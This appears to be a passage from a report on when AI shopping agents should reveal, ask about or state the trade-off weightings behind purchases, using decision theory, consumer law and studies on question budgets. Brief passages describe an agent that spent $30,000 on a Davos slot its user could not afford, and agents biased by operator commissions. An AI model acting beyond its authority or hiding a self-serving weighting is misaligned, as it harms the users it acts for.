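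If every price weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, A ranks first in 37% of the draws, B in 33% and C in 30%. But A also ranks last in half of the draws and C in the other half, while B never ranks last. *SMAA-2*, a later version of the method, counts all the ranks because counting only first places can favour extreme options over good compromises.

The percentages also depend on what the agent draws. If it draws rates between $0 and $100 per point instead of weights, A's share falls to 14%, and C leads B slightly, with both at about 43%. Neither way of drawing is more neutral than the other. Adding the luxury machine has a similar effect when the agent draws weights, because it widens the ranges. A's share falls from 37% to 19%, and C takes the lead with 41%. Salo and Hämäläinen show that the leader can change even when the scales stay fixed, because a new option wins draws that the options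 most like it would have won.

A share of 37% is therefore not a 37% chance that the user would prefer A, unless the agent knows how rates vary among its users and draws from that distribution. Sampling is still useful when there are many criteria, because it quickly shows which options rarely win. It can also use partial information. IMI PROTECT's *Stochastic Multi-criteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA)*, from a European project on medicines, used 100,000 draws and included one scenario in which the analysts knew only the order of the weights. Software by van Valkenhoef does the counting, and a companion package draws weights that satisfy linear limits like those in the minimum and maximum test.

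Some agents might skip this check and average the plausible weights. Boresta and colleagues tested averaging on hospital decisions, using weights supplied by language models. They compared the choice under average weights with the choice that performs best under the least favourable weights in the plausible range. The two differed in 10 of 16 comparisons of clinic schedules and in five of six comparisons of emergency departments. Averaging can therefore hide that the decision depends on the weights.

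### What a wrong rate costs

When the choice depends on the rate, the agent also needs to know how much a wrong choice would matter. Regret measures this as the gap between the chosen option and the best one, judged by the user's true rate. For the dishwashers, the agent can calculate regret from the dollar totals, with the failure risk priced at that rate. At $5 per point, for example, B comes to $560 and A to $470, so a user who gets B loses $90.

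| True rate per point | Regret for A | Regret for B | Regret for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | $90 | $245 |
| $30 | $160 | $0 | $80 |
| $100 | $990 | $130 | $0 |
| Worst case | $990 | $130 | $245 |

B has the smallest worst case. Choosing an option on this basis is the minimax regret rule. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, define it for any set U of utility functions that the user might have. The maximum regret of an option x is:

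MR(x) = max over u in U, and over every available option x′, of u(x′) − u(x)

The rule picks the option x with the smallest maximum regret (MR). For the dishwashers, the agent needs to check only the two ends of the range of rates, because a dishwasher's regret is always largest at one of them.

If the user's rate is between $5 and $100, buying B leaves the user at most $130 worse off than the ideal choice. Learning more about the rate could therefore save the user at most $130, not counting the trouble of asking. Salo and Hämäläinen suggest that an analyst can stop asking if the maximum loss is small enough.

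Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge the common objection that the rule is too cautious because it ignores how likely each rate is. Suppose that out of 100 users, 90 had a rate of $5, eight had a rate of $30 and two had a rate of $100. The average regret per user would be about $33 if the agent always bought A, and about $84 if it always bought B. An agent with good evidence about its users should use it. Boutilier and colleagues reply that such evidence is hard to get for something as complicated as a person's preferences, and that a good average does little for a user who ends up far from the best choice.

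The agent also has to decide which range of rates to consider, which the rule doesn't specify. With a range of $0 to $25, the rule selects A, whose worst regret is $110, compared with $140 for B. With a range of $5 to $150, it selects C, because B's worst regret rises to $280. An agent that reports "the safest choice" without giving the range is still hiding an assumption about the user, this time in the choice of range.

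An option the agent rejects can still change which of the others it picks. Suppose the agent finds a machine for $850 with a failure risk of 2%. At $100 per point, this machine beats C, so B's worst regret rises to $270, while C's stays at $245. The rule now picks C instead of B. The switch can be defended, because a user with a high rate does have more to lose by buying B once the new machine is available. But the agent would struggle to explain to a user why finding a machine it rejected changed its choice between the other two.

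The rule can also recommend an option that isn't best at any rate. With B sold out and a range of $5 to $50, D has the smallest worst regret, at $220, compared with $245 for C and $340 for A. D is a reasonable hedge if the agent can't find out more, but a poor purchase if one answer from the user would show whether to buy A or C.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a small regret doesn't show that anyone has learned the person's weights, and that a limit on regret for one set of options generally doesn't carry over to another. If the agent buys B because its worst case is acceptable, it shouldn't record that the user's rate is between $14 and $56.67 and use that range for the next purchase.

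### When the facts are uncertain

The failure risks used so far are estimates, which the agent probably took from a repair survey. Suppose B's true risk is 11% instead of 8%. Going from A to B then costs $140 more and lowers the risk by 7 points, or $20 a point. Going from B to C costs another $170 and lowers it by 6 points, or about $28 a point. The width of the range of rates at which B is best shrinks from about $43 to about $8. If B's risk were above roughly 12.1%, B wouldn't be the best choice at any rate.

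This matters even for the user whose earlier remarks put the rate between $30 and $50. B is the best machine at every rate in that range if the risk is 8%, but C is the best if the risk is 11%. In both cases the choice doesn't depend on the weights within that range. It depends entirely on the risk, which the user doesn't know and can't be expected to supply. At a rate of $40, buying B based on the 8% figure costs the user $70 if the risk is really 11%.

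An error of three points is quite possible. If 16 of 200 owners in the survey reported a failure, the observed rate is 8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 13%. With 160 failures among 2,000 owners, it runs from about 7% to 9%. The agent can reduce this uncertainty by finding a larger survey or a second source, but not by asking the user how much reliability is worth.

The agent can include both kinds of uncertainty in the same analysis, as long as it keeps them separate. *Imprecise Swing Weighting for Multi-Attribute Utility Elicitation Based on Partial Preferences* (Troffaes and Sahlin, 2017) does this for a decision about how to remove an invasive species from a lake or river system. Using invented figures, it gives mechanical removal a 5% to 25% chance of success, and draining and dredging a 40% to 70% chance. It combines these ranges with limits on the weights of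 cost, feasibility and three other criteria, so the results reflect uncertainty about both what will happen and what people value.

To find out whether the rate or the failure risks affect the choice, the agent can vary one while holding the other fixed. It first keeps the failure risks at their best estimates and moves the rate across the admissible range. It then fixes the rate and moves each failure risk across its plausible range. If only the rate changes the winner, more data about the machines won't help. If only the risks change it, the agent should go back to the repair survey. If both do, it usually makes sense to look up the facts first, because better figures may settle the choice without the agent having to ask a question.

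Some scores are matters of opinion, and the user may be the best source for them. Using the MultiPref judgements, Pan and colleagues first applied the dominance rule to each person's own scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then replaced those scores with the average of three other people's. On the same 2,707 comparisons, verdicts that contradicted the person's overall favourite rose from 0.6% to 28.8%, even though the rule uses no weights. A dishwasher's failure rate is the same for every buyer, but an agent could make the same mistake if it used other people's reviews to score a machine's looks or ease of use.

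## Deciding when an unstated weighting must be shown

An agent may know that price and reliability conflict, and roughly how bad a wrong guess would be, and still not know whether to tell the user, since many assumptions are too trivial to mention. An assumption is material, meaning the user must see it, if it could change the choice in a way the user would care about. Judging what the user would care about is hard when the user hasn't yet said anything on the subject.

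Courts and regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because doctors, sellers and estate agents also know things that their patients and customers don't. The resulting standards differ on what must be disclosed. Nobody wrote them with weightings in mind, so it helps to apply each possible test to the dishwasher first.

### Six tests for one dishwasher

Suppose the agent has chosen machine B using equal weights, which imply a rate of $23.85 per point of failure risk, and the user has revealed nothing more about the trade-off.

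The simplest test is whether another weighting would change the purchase. Here it would, because B is the best choice only if a point is worth between $14 and $56.67. Any sensible standard needs this test, but used alone it would flag far too many choices. If a second shop sold machine B for $518 and delivered it a day later, the choice of shop would depend on whether a day's wait was worth $2, and hardly anyone would want a message about that.

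Requiring a minimum amount of regret before the weighting must be shown removes such cases. If the user's rate could be anywhere from $5 to $100, buying B could leave the user $130 worse off than the best choice, a quarter of the machine's price. The minimum is hard to set because a loss of $130 could mean a late rent payment for one user and go unnoticed by another. Regret also doesn't measure the extra cash spent, which people do notice. A user with a rate of $13 who receives B has spent $140 more than A costs, for 10 points of reliability worth $130 to that user. The regret is only $10, but the user might well be annoyed about the $140.

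The agent could instead consider what a reasonable buyer would want to know. Most people who asked for "a good price" would probably want to hear that a machine $140 cheaper existed and why the agent passed it over. This test works even when the agent knows nothing about the user, but it gives everyone the same answer. A user who mentioned that the last dishwasher flooded the kitchen probably cares more than most about breakdowns. A landlord buying for twelve flats would lose up to $1,560 instead of $130. A test based on this particular user accounts for both facts, but it gives the agent little help with a one-line request from a stranger, where the first test still works.

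It also matters whether the user can undo the purchase, though the user doesn't need to approve the weighting behind something as small as a sandwich just because it can't be returned. A right of return limits the loss only if the user learns about the assumption. Suppose the shop will exchange an unwanted machine for a $40 collection fee. A user with a rate of $100 who learns about the assumption can swap B for C and lose $40, instead of the $130 they would lose if they never found out. So if returns are easy, the agent can wait until after the purchase to show the assumption, but it still has to show it.

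The remaining test is whether the agent's operator gains from the weighting. An operator that earns a 3% commission makes $11.40 on A, $15.60 on B and $20.70 on C. If the agent chooses C instead of B, the user pays $170 more and the operator earns $5.10 more. Someone who sees only the final choice can't tell whether the agent chose C out of caution about reliability or because of the higher commission.

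### What existing standards count as material

The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, counts an omission or practice as material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or conduct towards it (*Policy Statement on Deception*, 1983). It judges this from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably or, where a seller targets a group such as children or the terminally ill, a reasonable member of that group. It lists cost, durability, performance and quality among the subjects likely to be material, so both dishwasher criteria qualify. The FTC sets no minimum loss, and treats the information as material and injury as likely if consumers would have chosen differently. This is close to the test of whether another weighting would change the purchase.

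But to be deceptive, an omission must be likely to mislead as well as material, and the FTC notes that some omissions are not deceptive even when consumers would benefit from the information. An agent that reports "I bought machine B" has arguably misled nobody, but one that reports "B is the best machine for you" has implied that it knows what the user would pay for reliability. The FTC generally leaves honest opinions alone when consumers understand where they come from, but it can act when someone misrepresents the basis for an opinion. The FTC's statement also deals mainly with sellers, whom buyers expect to favour their own products, whereas a user presumably expects more from an agent than not being deceived.

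Doctors have to meet a higher standard. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a diabetic woman's obstetrician had not told her of a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. The obstetrician routinely withheld this information, believing that most women who heard it would ask for a caesarean section and that this was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and lack of oxygen caused a catastrophic injury. In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Kerr and Lord Reed held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would.

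The second half of that test comes from an Australian case, Rogers v Whitaker, about the risk that a patient already blind in one eye would go blind in the other. Lord Kerr and Lord Reed also endorse a later Australian judge's warning that courts should not be quick to set this half aside merely because the patient didn't ask certain questions. Similarly, a dishwasher buyer who doesn't mention breakdowns may still care about them.

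*Montgomery* is the closest legal parallel to silent weighting. The obstetrician knew the risks of both kinds of birth, weighed them by her own values and kept the patient from weighing them differently. The court accepted that assessing the risks takes medical skill but held that the patient decides which risks to run. Similarly, an agent can be very good at finding failure rates and still have no special knowledge of what this user would pay to avoid a failure. The court also held that a percentage alone can't determine whether a risk is material, because a risk's significance depends on its consequences, what the patient hopes to gain and the alternatives.

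The parallel is weaker here because the court based the rule on patients' dignity and their right to decide what happens to their bodies, which are hard to invoke over the price of a dishwasher. A consultation also gives doctor and patient time to talk, while a user delegates a purchase partly to avoid such a conversation. Finally, the duty covers risks and alternatives but not the weights behind the doctor's advice, although a patient who knows the alternatives can apply their own weights. An agent might therefore serve the user better by describing the machine it rejected ("A costs $140 less but is 10 percentage points more likely to fail") than by reporting a weight.

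Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of someone else, seems the obvious place to look for a rule. Section 8.11 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, covers an agent's duty to inform the principal, the person the agent acts for. A Wisconsin court had already held in 1923, in *Hustad v. Drives*, that an agent must tell the principal every material fact about the business or property in the agent's hands. Section 8.06 of the Restatement shows what "material" can mean. An agent who wants the principal's consent to a conflict of interest must disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, unless the principal already knows them or doesn't want to know them.

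REINSW's *Decoding the duty to disclose* (2023), written for estate agents in New South Wales, reports an even stricter rule from that state's Supreme Court, under which an estate agent who is unsure whether information is material should disclose it. That makes sense for a house, which most people sell only a few times in their lives. An AI agent that followed the same rule when buying groceries and train tickets would explain its choices far too often.

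Agency law is also limited in scope, because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons who both agree to it. A program can't agree to anything, so any duty would have to fall on the company behind it, and only if that company had agreed to act for the user. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* describes a US Senate bill that would settle this by giving AI agents fiduciary duties, or legal duties of loyalty, to consumers. The bill would also require that consumers be able to understand what their agents do.

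Of these standards, only the European Union's rule on rankings deals with weightings directly. Article 7(4a) of Directive 2005/29/EC requires online marketplaces to disclose the main parameters they use to rank search results and the relative importance of each. According to EU Monitor, the directive's wider test treats an omission as misleading if the average consumer needs the information for an informed decision and would probably make a different purchase without it.

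Even so, a marketplace could publish the relative importance of its parameters and tell users very little. A statement that price counts for more than reliability would be true of a price weight of 0.55, which leads to B among the four dishwashers, and of 0.7, which leads to A. If reliability counts for more, the result could be B or C. The statement also leaves out the ranges, and it describes a formula for all shoppers instead of an assumption about one shopper. Better Regulation's *Article 3 Amendments to Directive 2005/29/EC* defines ranking in terms of the relative prominence a trader gives to products. An agent that buys one machine without showing a list arguably gives no product prominence, so the rule might also not cover it.

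### Recent guidance on shopping agents

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), includes an example of a comparison service whose agent asks customers for their preferences and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The CMA expects such a service to disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and what links it has with suppliers. The business remains responsible for what the agent does, even if another company built it.

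*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a CMA research paper, describes an imaginary agent that manages a person's shopping and household finances and alerts them before high-impact or irreversible decisions. The paper lists decisions that don't reflect the consumer's preferences as a risk, and its suggested safeguards include mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions. When Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain in November, the CMA (2026) added that users need the right information at the right time and must be able to control the agent easily.

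This guidance supports telling users about ranking methods and commercial ties, and checking with them before serious actions. It doesn't settle when a weighting becomes material. The CMA gives no figure for "high-impact", so buying a $520 dishwasher may or may not qualify.

The CMA and three other regulators also issued a joint statement in October, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). In November, a letter to ministers from the DRCF (2026) set out what the regulators expect of firms that launch such agents. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), a law firm's summary, cites a survey from a related report by the regulators in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. Consumers also worried far more about an unauthorised payment they couldn't reverse than about a bad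 café recommendation. This gives some support for special treatment of purchases that are hard to undo, although an unauthorised payment is a different problem from a poor weighting in an authorised one.

Stanford HAI's August 2026 policy brief, *Designing Loyalty*, states that no requirements or standardised mechanisms currently exist for disclosing the conflicts of interest of companies that develop and deploy agents. The claim about requirements is too strong for Britain, where the CMA had already told comparison services to disclose their links with suppliers. The brief's point about the lack of a standardised mechanism is better supported, since the CMA leaves the form of disclosure to each business.

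### A combined test

None of these standards provides a complete test for an agent's weightings, but their parts suggest one. An unstated weighting is a material assumption if another weighting that is plausible for this user would change the choice, and at least one of these is also true:

- the possible regret is large enough that a reasonable person in the user's position would want to know, or the agent has reason to think that this user would;
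- the agent's operator gains from the weighting, however small the regret.

A user can tell the agent not to mention ordinary weightings. That instruction doesn't cover a weighting that benefits the operator unless the user knows what the operator gains. Before making a purchase that would be costly to undo, the agent has to show the user the weighting it has assumed.

Most of the parts have some authority behind them. The FTC and the EU directive both look at whether the information would change the purchase. *Montgomery* considers both the reasonable person and the particular patient, and it allows patients to decline information. Agency law has special rules for conflicts of interest. The CMA's research paper supports speaking up before an irreversible step. However, applying these sources to weightings is a proposal, as is the minimum amount of regret, which isn't in the FTC's definition.

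An agent with no other information could use a rough minimum such as 5% of the price, which is $26 for machine B. No court or regulator cited here supports 5% over 3% or 10%, and the objection to percentages in *Montgomery* applies to any percentage. A percentage also works badly for large purchases, since 5% of a $30,000 fee is $1,500. An operator could cap the minimum, for example by treating any possible regret above $50 as large.

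The range of plausible rates probably matters more than the minimum. Narrowing the range to $13 to $40 cuts B's worst regret from $130 to $10, so an agent could make almost any assumption look trivial by choosing a narrow range. The agent needs evidence to justify a narrow range, such as the user's earlier remarks or data on how much buyers differ.

### Objections to showing the weighting

Almost every choice involves some unstated weighting. Buying a dishwasher also involves noise, energy use, colour, delivery and the retailer's reputation, and ten criteria can conflict in 45 pairs. An agent that reported every conflict would be useless. However, most of them have little or no effect on which machine is chosen, and the combined test leaves them out. The FTC reasoned similarly when it rejected a proposed requirement for nutrition disclosures in advertisements, noting that the need for a disclosure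 would depend on the nutritional claim an advertisement made. Likewise, an agent that presents three machines for the user to compare has less to explain than one that names the best.

The agent should calculate regret over all the plausible weights at once. Five weightings that could each cost the user $10 might together cost $50, but an agent that tests them one at a time would report none of them because each amount is too small.

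Some critics of disclosure argue that it doesn't protect people who don't read it. Legal standards already address this problem. The FTC warns that fine print may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable consumers may read only the headline. In *Montgomery*, the court held that doctors don't fulfil their duty by bombarding patients with technical information or routinely asking for a signature. By the same reasoning, an agent doesn't show a weighting by putting "price 0.5, reliability 0.5" on a settings page. It could instead write: "I assumed you would pay about $24 to avoid a one-in-a-hundred chance of a breakdown, so I passed over a machine that costs $140 less." The legal sources offer no evidence on whether users would read that sentence, and the risk that they would ignore it is a good reason to keep such messages rare.

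A harder objection to answer is that people who delegate a purchase have agreed to the agent's judgement. Agency law gives this some support. According to a law course from Sophia, an online education company, a principal's instructions can be broad enough to give the agent discretion, and an agent who acts reasonably isn't liable if the principal later disowns the result. In *Montgomery*, the court also accepted that a patient may prefer not to discuss the risks. If a user writes "buy whichever you think best and don't ask me", an agent that raises the trade-off anyway is ignoring an instruction.

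But a request for "a reliable dishwasher at a good price" contains no such instruction. A principal's consent to an agent's conduct also counts only for a specific transaction or a predictable type of one, and only after the agent has disclosed the material facts (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). The Restatement applies these conditions to conflicts of interest, so they show that delegating a purchase isn't consent to a hidden commission, but not that the user must approve every trade-off.

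For ordinary trade-offs, users can't know what judgement they are agreeing to when models' rates differ as widely as they did in Kireyev's hotel tests.

A final objection is that any test based on regret treats honest mistakes and conflicts of interest alike, although a hidden conflict is worse. Either can cost a user the same $130, but their effects differ over many purchases. A poor guess at the trade-off rate will often be too high for some users and too low for others, and the operator has good reason to correct it when they complain. A percentage commission rewards the operator for selling more expensive machines to everyone and for leaving the trade-off rate uncorrected. The Restatement bars an agent from taking a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business unless the principal gives informed consent. The combined test therefore sets no minimum regret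 when the operator gains.

Honest guesses can also be biased, as when Kireyev's models gave review scores more weight than travellers do. Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove its effect. A user who learns about a 3% commission still doesn't know whether it raised the rate from $20 to $60. An operator that charged a flat $15 per purchase would have no such reason to favour C over B.

### Four purchases

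Two shops sell machine B, one for $520 with delivery on Thursday and the other for $518 with delivery on Friday. The agent chooses the cheaper shop. If a day's wait matters to the user as much as $5, the user loses the equivalent of $3. This weighting isn't material, so the agent can place the order without mentioning it. If only the cheaper shop pays the operator a commission, the agent should mention the weighting even though the loss is still $3, because the user should know that the operator had a reason to prefer that shop. The agent also couldn't place the order without comment if the user had mentioned needing the machine by Thursday, because delivery would then be a hard limit.

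In the next purchase, the agent has good evidence from past purchases that the user's rate is between $13 and $40 per point, and it buys B. If the rate is $13, A would have been better by $10, so the possible regret is about 2% of the price. That isn't material for most people, although the agent should still report what it paid. It could be material to a user who has said that every dollar counts this month.

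The same $10 would deserve more attention if it recurred. A $10 mistake in every weekly grocery order would cost the user $520 over a year, as much as machine B. The FTC is more hesitant to bring complaints about cheap, frequently bought products that consumers can easily evaluate, because sellers want repeat customers and have little reason to mislead them. This reasoning applies less when an agent does the shopping, because the user sees the groceries that arrive but not the ones the agent passed over, and so has less chance to notice a problem.

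In the third purchase, the agent has only the one-line request, so any rate from $5 to $100 is plausible and the possible regret is $130. That is 25% of the price, so the weighting is material whether the minimum is 3%, 5% or 10%. B's small worst-case regret is a good reason to choose it, but the agent should still show the assumption. If the shop exchanges machines cheaply, the agent could do this in the order confirmation. Otherwise, the user needs to see the assumption before the agent pays.

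CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* retells a New York Times story about the fourth purchase. Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a start-up, told an agent made by Tasklet to get him a chance to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent secured a slot for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions.

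The report doesn't mention whether Heyneman had set a budget or whether he ended up paying. If he hadn't set one, the agent assumed the slot was worth at least $30,000 to him. If it had been worth $5,000, the regret would have been $25,000. Any reasonable person would want to know about an assumption that large before the agent committed them to anything. Under the Restatement, a human agent has authority to act only if the agent reasonably believes the principal wishes it. It is hard to see how an instruction to find a speaking opportunity could support that belief at this price.

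An agent could still miss the problem if it compared only different ways of getting a slot. If the $30,000 offer was the only one available, it would rank first under every weighting, and the agent would find no conflict to report because it had not considered declining. The medical guidance quoted in *Montgomery* requires doctors to explain the option of having no treatment, and an agent making a large purchase should likewise include buying nothing among its options.

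If Heyneman had set a budget below $30,000, the agent broke a hard limit, which is a different problem from an unstated weighting. Showing him its assumptions would not have given it permission to exceed the budget.

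## Choosing whether to ask, state the assumption or go ahead

When a weighting is material, an agent can ask the user before buying, or buy and tell the user what it assumed. If the weighting isn't material, the agent can go ahead without comment. The best response depends on how much is at stake, whether the user can undo the purchase, whether the agent already knows how the user would answer, and how much trouble a message would cause.

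If one machine is the best choice however the user might weigh price against reliability, the agent can go ahead and buy it. Otherwise, the agent has to choose between asking the user and stating its assumption, which is harder because it has to estimate how much an answer would help.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 25% chance that the user's rate is $5 per point, a 50% chance that it is $30 and a 25% chance that it is $100. These chances are invented, but an operator could estimate real ones from past customers. Weighting each machine's regret by these chances gives an expected regret of $327.50 for A, $55 for B and $101.25 for C, so an agent that has to choose without asking should buy B. If it knew the rate, it would always buy the best machine and have no regret, so an answer that gives the rate is worth $55.

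Decision analysts call this amount the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace the idea to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and apply it to AI agents. For a question q, the value is:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(after answer y) − V(now)

Here p(y) is the chance of each possible answer y, and V is the expected value of the best choice, given what the agent believes at that point. The agent picks the question with the highest value and asks it only if that value exceeds the penalty for asking. It recalculates the values after each answer.

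For the dishwashers, the agent could ask any of these questions:

| Question | Answers that change the purchase | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "A or B?" | A (25% chance, saves $90) | $22.50 |
| "B or C?" | C (25% chance, saves $130) | $32.50 |
| "A, B or C?" | A (25%, saves $90) or C (25%, saves $130) | $55.00 |

If the agent can ask about only two machines at a time, it should start with "B or C?", because the user might not answer a second question. If the user picks C, the agent is done. If the user picks B, the chance that the rate is $5 rises from a quarter to a third, which raises the value of asking "A or B?" from $22.50 to $30. An agent that put the cost of an interruption at $25 would therefore be wrong to rule out "A or B?" at the start.

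Asking the three-way question gets the full $55 from one interruption. It also tells the user about A, the cheaper machine, whereas "B or C?" offers only a more expensive alternative to B. A user with a rate of $5 would answer B and might never find out that A exists. An operator that earns a commission would have an obvious reason to leave A out.

Answering takes perhaps two minutes, which is worth $1 to someone who values an hour at $30. The interruption may cost more, since the user has to stop doing something else and remember what the agent was buying. But even if asking costs the user $20, the three-way question is clearly worth asking. For a $5 sandwich with the same proportions, the answer would be worth only about 50 cents, so the agent should just buy it.

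The result depends heavily on the probabilities. If the agent had good evidence of a 96% chance that the rate was $30, and a 2% chance each that it was $5 or $100, a full answer would be worth only $4.40, so the agent shouldn't ask if an interruption costs $5. The user could still lose $130, and some users would want to know that. The agent can then state its assumption instead of interrupting, because the weighting can still matter when the expected value of asking is low.

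### When a statement is enough

Stating the assumption lets the user correct a wrong guess without delaying the purchase, but only if the user reads the message in time and can still change the order. Suppose the agent buys B based on the original chances of 25%, 50% and 25%, and explains why. A user with a rate of $5 or $100 who reads the message will switch machines if that costs less than keeping B.

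| Terms for changing the order | Value if every user reads the message | Value if half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $55 | $27.50 |
| $40 collection fee | $35 | $17.50 |
| No changes | $0 | $0 |

When changes are free and users read their messages, stating the assumption does as much good as asking and takes less of their time. If a change costs $40 and half of users read their messages, asking is better as long as its extra cost, including the delay, is no more than $37.50. Someone with a broken dishwasher, for example, may be washing up by hand until the agent gets a reply.

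The agent can also announce the purchase in advance: "I'll order B at 6 pm unless you tell me otherwise." This lets users change the choice for free, but only if they see the message before 6 pm. If the shop takes no returns and the weighting is material, the agent should wait for a reply, since a user who hasn't answered may not have seen the message.

### Letting a model estimate the value

The dishwasher calculation is simple because the agent knows the prices and failure rates and only has to guess how likely each trade-off rate is. In most tasks it has to guess more. Dong and colleagues had language models make these guesses. Each model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, predicts the answers to a set of closed questions, and estimates how each answer would change the probabilities.

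The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. The models had to identify an animal from a list of 100, diagnose one of 15 diseases from real doctor-patient conversations, predict which of three flights a user would prefer, and buy a product from a request with details removed.

A common alternative is to keep asking until the model's confidence passes a fixed threshold, regardless of the stakes. Dong and colleagues gave 1 point for identifying the right animal and 10 for the right diagnosis, with the same penalty per question. In their example, the value-of-information method kept asking about the diagnosis for several rounds after the confidence rule had stopped. An agent that buys both sandwiches and dishwashers also needs to adjust how much it asks to the stakes of each purchase.

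Across all the tasks, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each condition. It lost when questions were most expensive. These are the scores for Gemini on the animal and diagnosis tasks combined:

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
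| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.96 |

When the penalty for asking a question was 0.20, the best policy was to ask nothing. The method asks only when it expects a question's value to exceed the penalty, so with accurate estimates it shouldn't do worse on average than asking nothing. Gemini therefore probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. An agent that relies on a model's estimates should therefore require a margin, perhaps asking only when the estimated value is at least twice the penalty. For the dishwasher, the agent can calculate the regrets directly and use the model only to estimate the probabilities.

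### Limiting the number of questions

A simpler way to avoid pestering users is to cap the number of questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested such a cap, which they call an interruption budget, with eight models, including GPT-6-Astra, Grok-4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. The 382 tasks covered online shopping and customer service in retail, airlines and telecoms. Simulated users started with a vague request and gave details only when asked. The budget allowed one, two or three questions per task, not counting compulsory steps such as logging in.

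Since some questions are more annoying than others, Zhang and colleagues also measured the user-attention cost of each session:

A = Σ [1 + e(q) + w(q)]

The sum covers every question the agent asked. A language model rates each question's readability from 0 to 20 and its value from 0 to 10. The penalty for reading effort, e(q), is 1 − readability ÷ 20, and the penalty for an avoidable question, w(q), is 1 − value ÷ 10. A question gets a high value only if the answer isn't already in the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it and the user can supply it. The two penalties can be weighted differently, but the researchers set both weights to 1, so each question adds between 1 and 3 to the sum.

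Suppose the model rated the question "A, B or C?", with each machine's price and failure rate included, at 18 for readability and 9 for value. Its penalty would be 1.2 units. "How important is price to you?" might score 16 for readability and 3 for value, giving a penalty of 1.9 units. The second question is shorter, but the answer wouldn't tell the agent which machine to buy.

To check the formula, two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. Nearly all of this agreement came from the ratings of question value. The number of words in the questions predicted the annotators' judgments little better than chance, so a fairly long question may be acceptable if the answer matters. But the annotators only read transcripts of simulated conversations,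 and a busy shopper might mind long questions more.

These are the average results of each budget, compared with unlimited questions:

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Share of task reward kept | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The reward is the benchmark's score for completing the task. Agents earned much of it without asking anything, so the third column makes a one-question budget look less limiting than it is. Measured against an agent that never asks, one question gave only half the improvement that unlimited questions did. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a three-question budget is worthwhile for users who would give up more than about two points of reward, on a 100-point scale, to save one unit of attention.

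Telling the models to ask sparingly cut attention cost by only 16%, and the researchers' version of the value-of-information method didn't reduce it at all. This is weak evidence against the original method, because their version measured how much a question would reveal about the user's needs, whereas Dong and colleagues measure how much it would improve the final choice. For example, an agent could learn a lot about a user's taste in kitchens and still buy the same dishwasher.

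Models differed greatly in how well they asked. On the telecoms tasks without a budget, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When the researchers valued a unit of attention at three points of reward, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one. A company that changes its agent's model may therefore need to change the budget too.

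When the number of questions is limited, the agent can choose between them by estimating what each is worth in dollars. Suppose it may ask only one, and there is a 10% chance that B won't fit under the counter. If the shop takes no returns, asking about the space is worth about $52, almost as much as asking about the rate. If the shop exchanges machines for $40, asking about the space is worth about $4.

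Zhang and colleagues tried a second way of choosing, which they call memory-guided review. Before the agent asks a question, the model checks it against a record of everything the user has said and a summary of what the agent has found. It then approves the question, replaces it with a better one or blocks it. The review reduced the demand on the user's attention by about another 13% under the same budgets, with little loss of reward. It removed 20% of the questions rated lowest in value and only 5% of those rated highest. Without the record, the review blocked good and bad questions alike and slightly reduced the reward.

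In the shopping tasks, the review also sometimes wrongly treated options listed on a product page as things the user had already chosen. In a trade-off, an agent could similarly read that machine C has a 5% failure risk and record that the user wants that risk. Requiring evidence for each blocked question largely fixed this error in the shopping tasks and raised reward by 5.2 points for the three models tested, but the fix didn't carry over to retail customer service.

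Asking too little was the larger problem in those shopping tasks. Each user request left out about seven requirements, and the agents discovered only 31% of them even when they could ask unlimited questions. A budget doesn't make an agent ask questions it would otherwise omit. The attention formula also counts only the agent's requests to the user, not its stated assumptions, although the user still has to read them. An operator that judged its agent by this formula alone might end up with one that states far too many assumptions.

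Question budgets may also work less well on other kinds of tasks. On research tasks, where users held back two to 20 clues, budgets of one to eight questions reduced the demand on users' attention by only about 16% and lowered reward by 3.1 points.

### Inferring the rate from the user's own words

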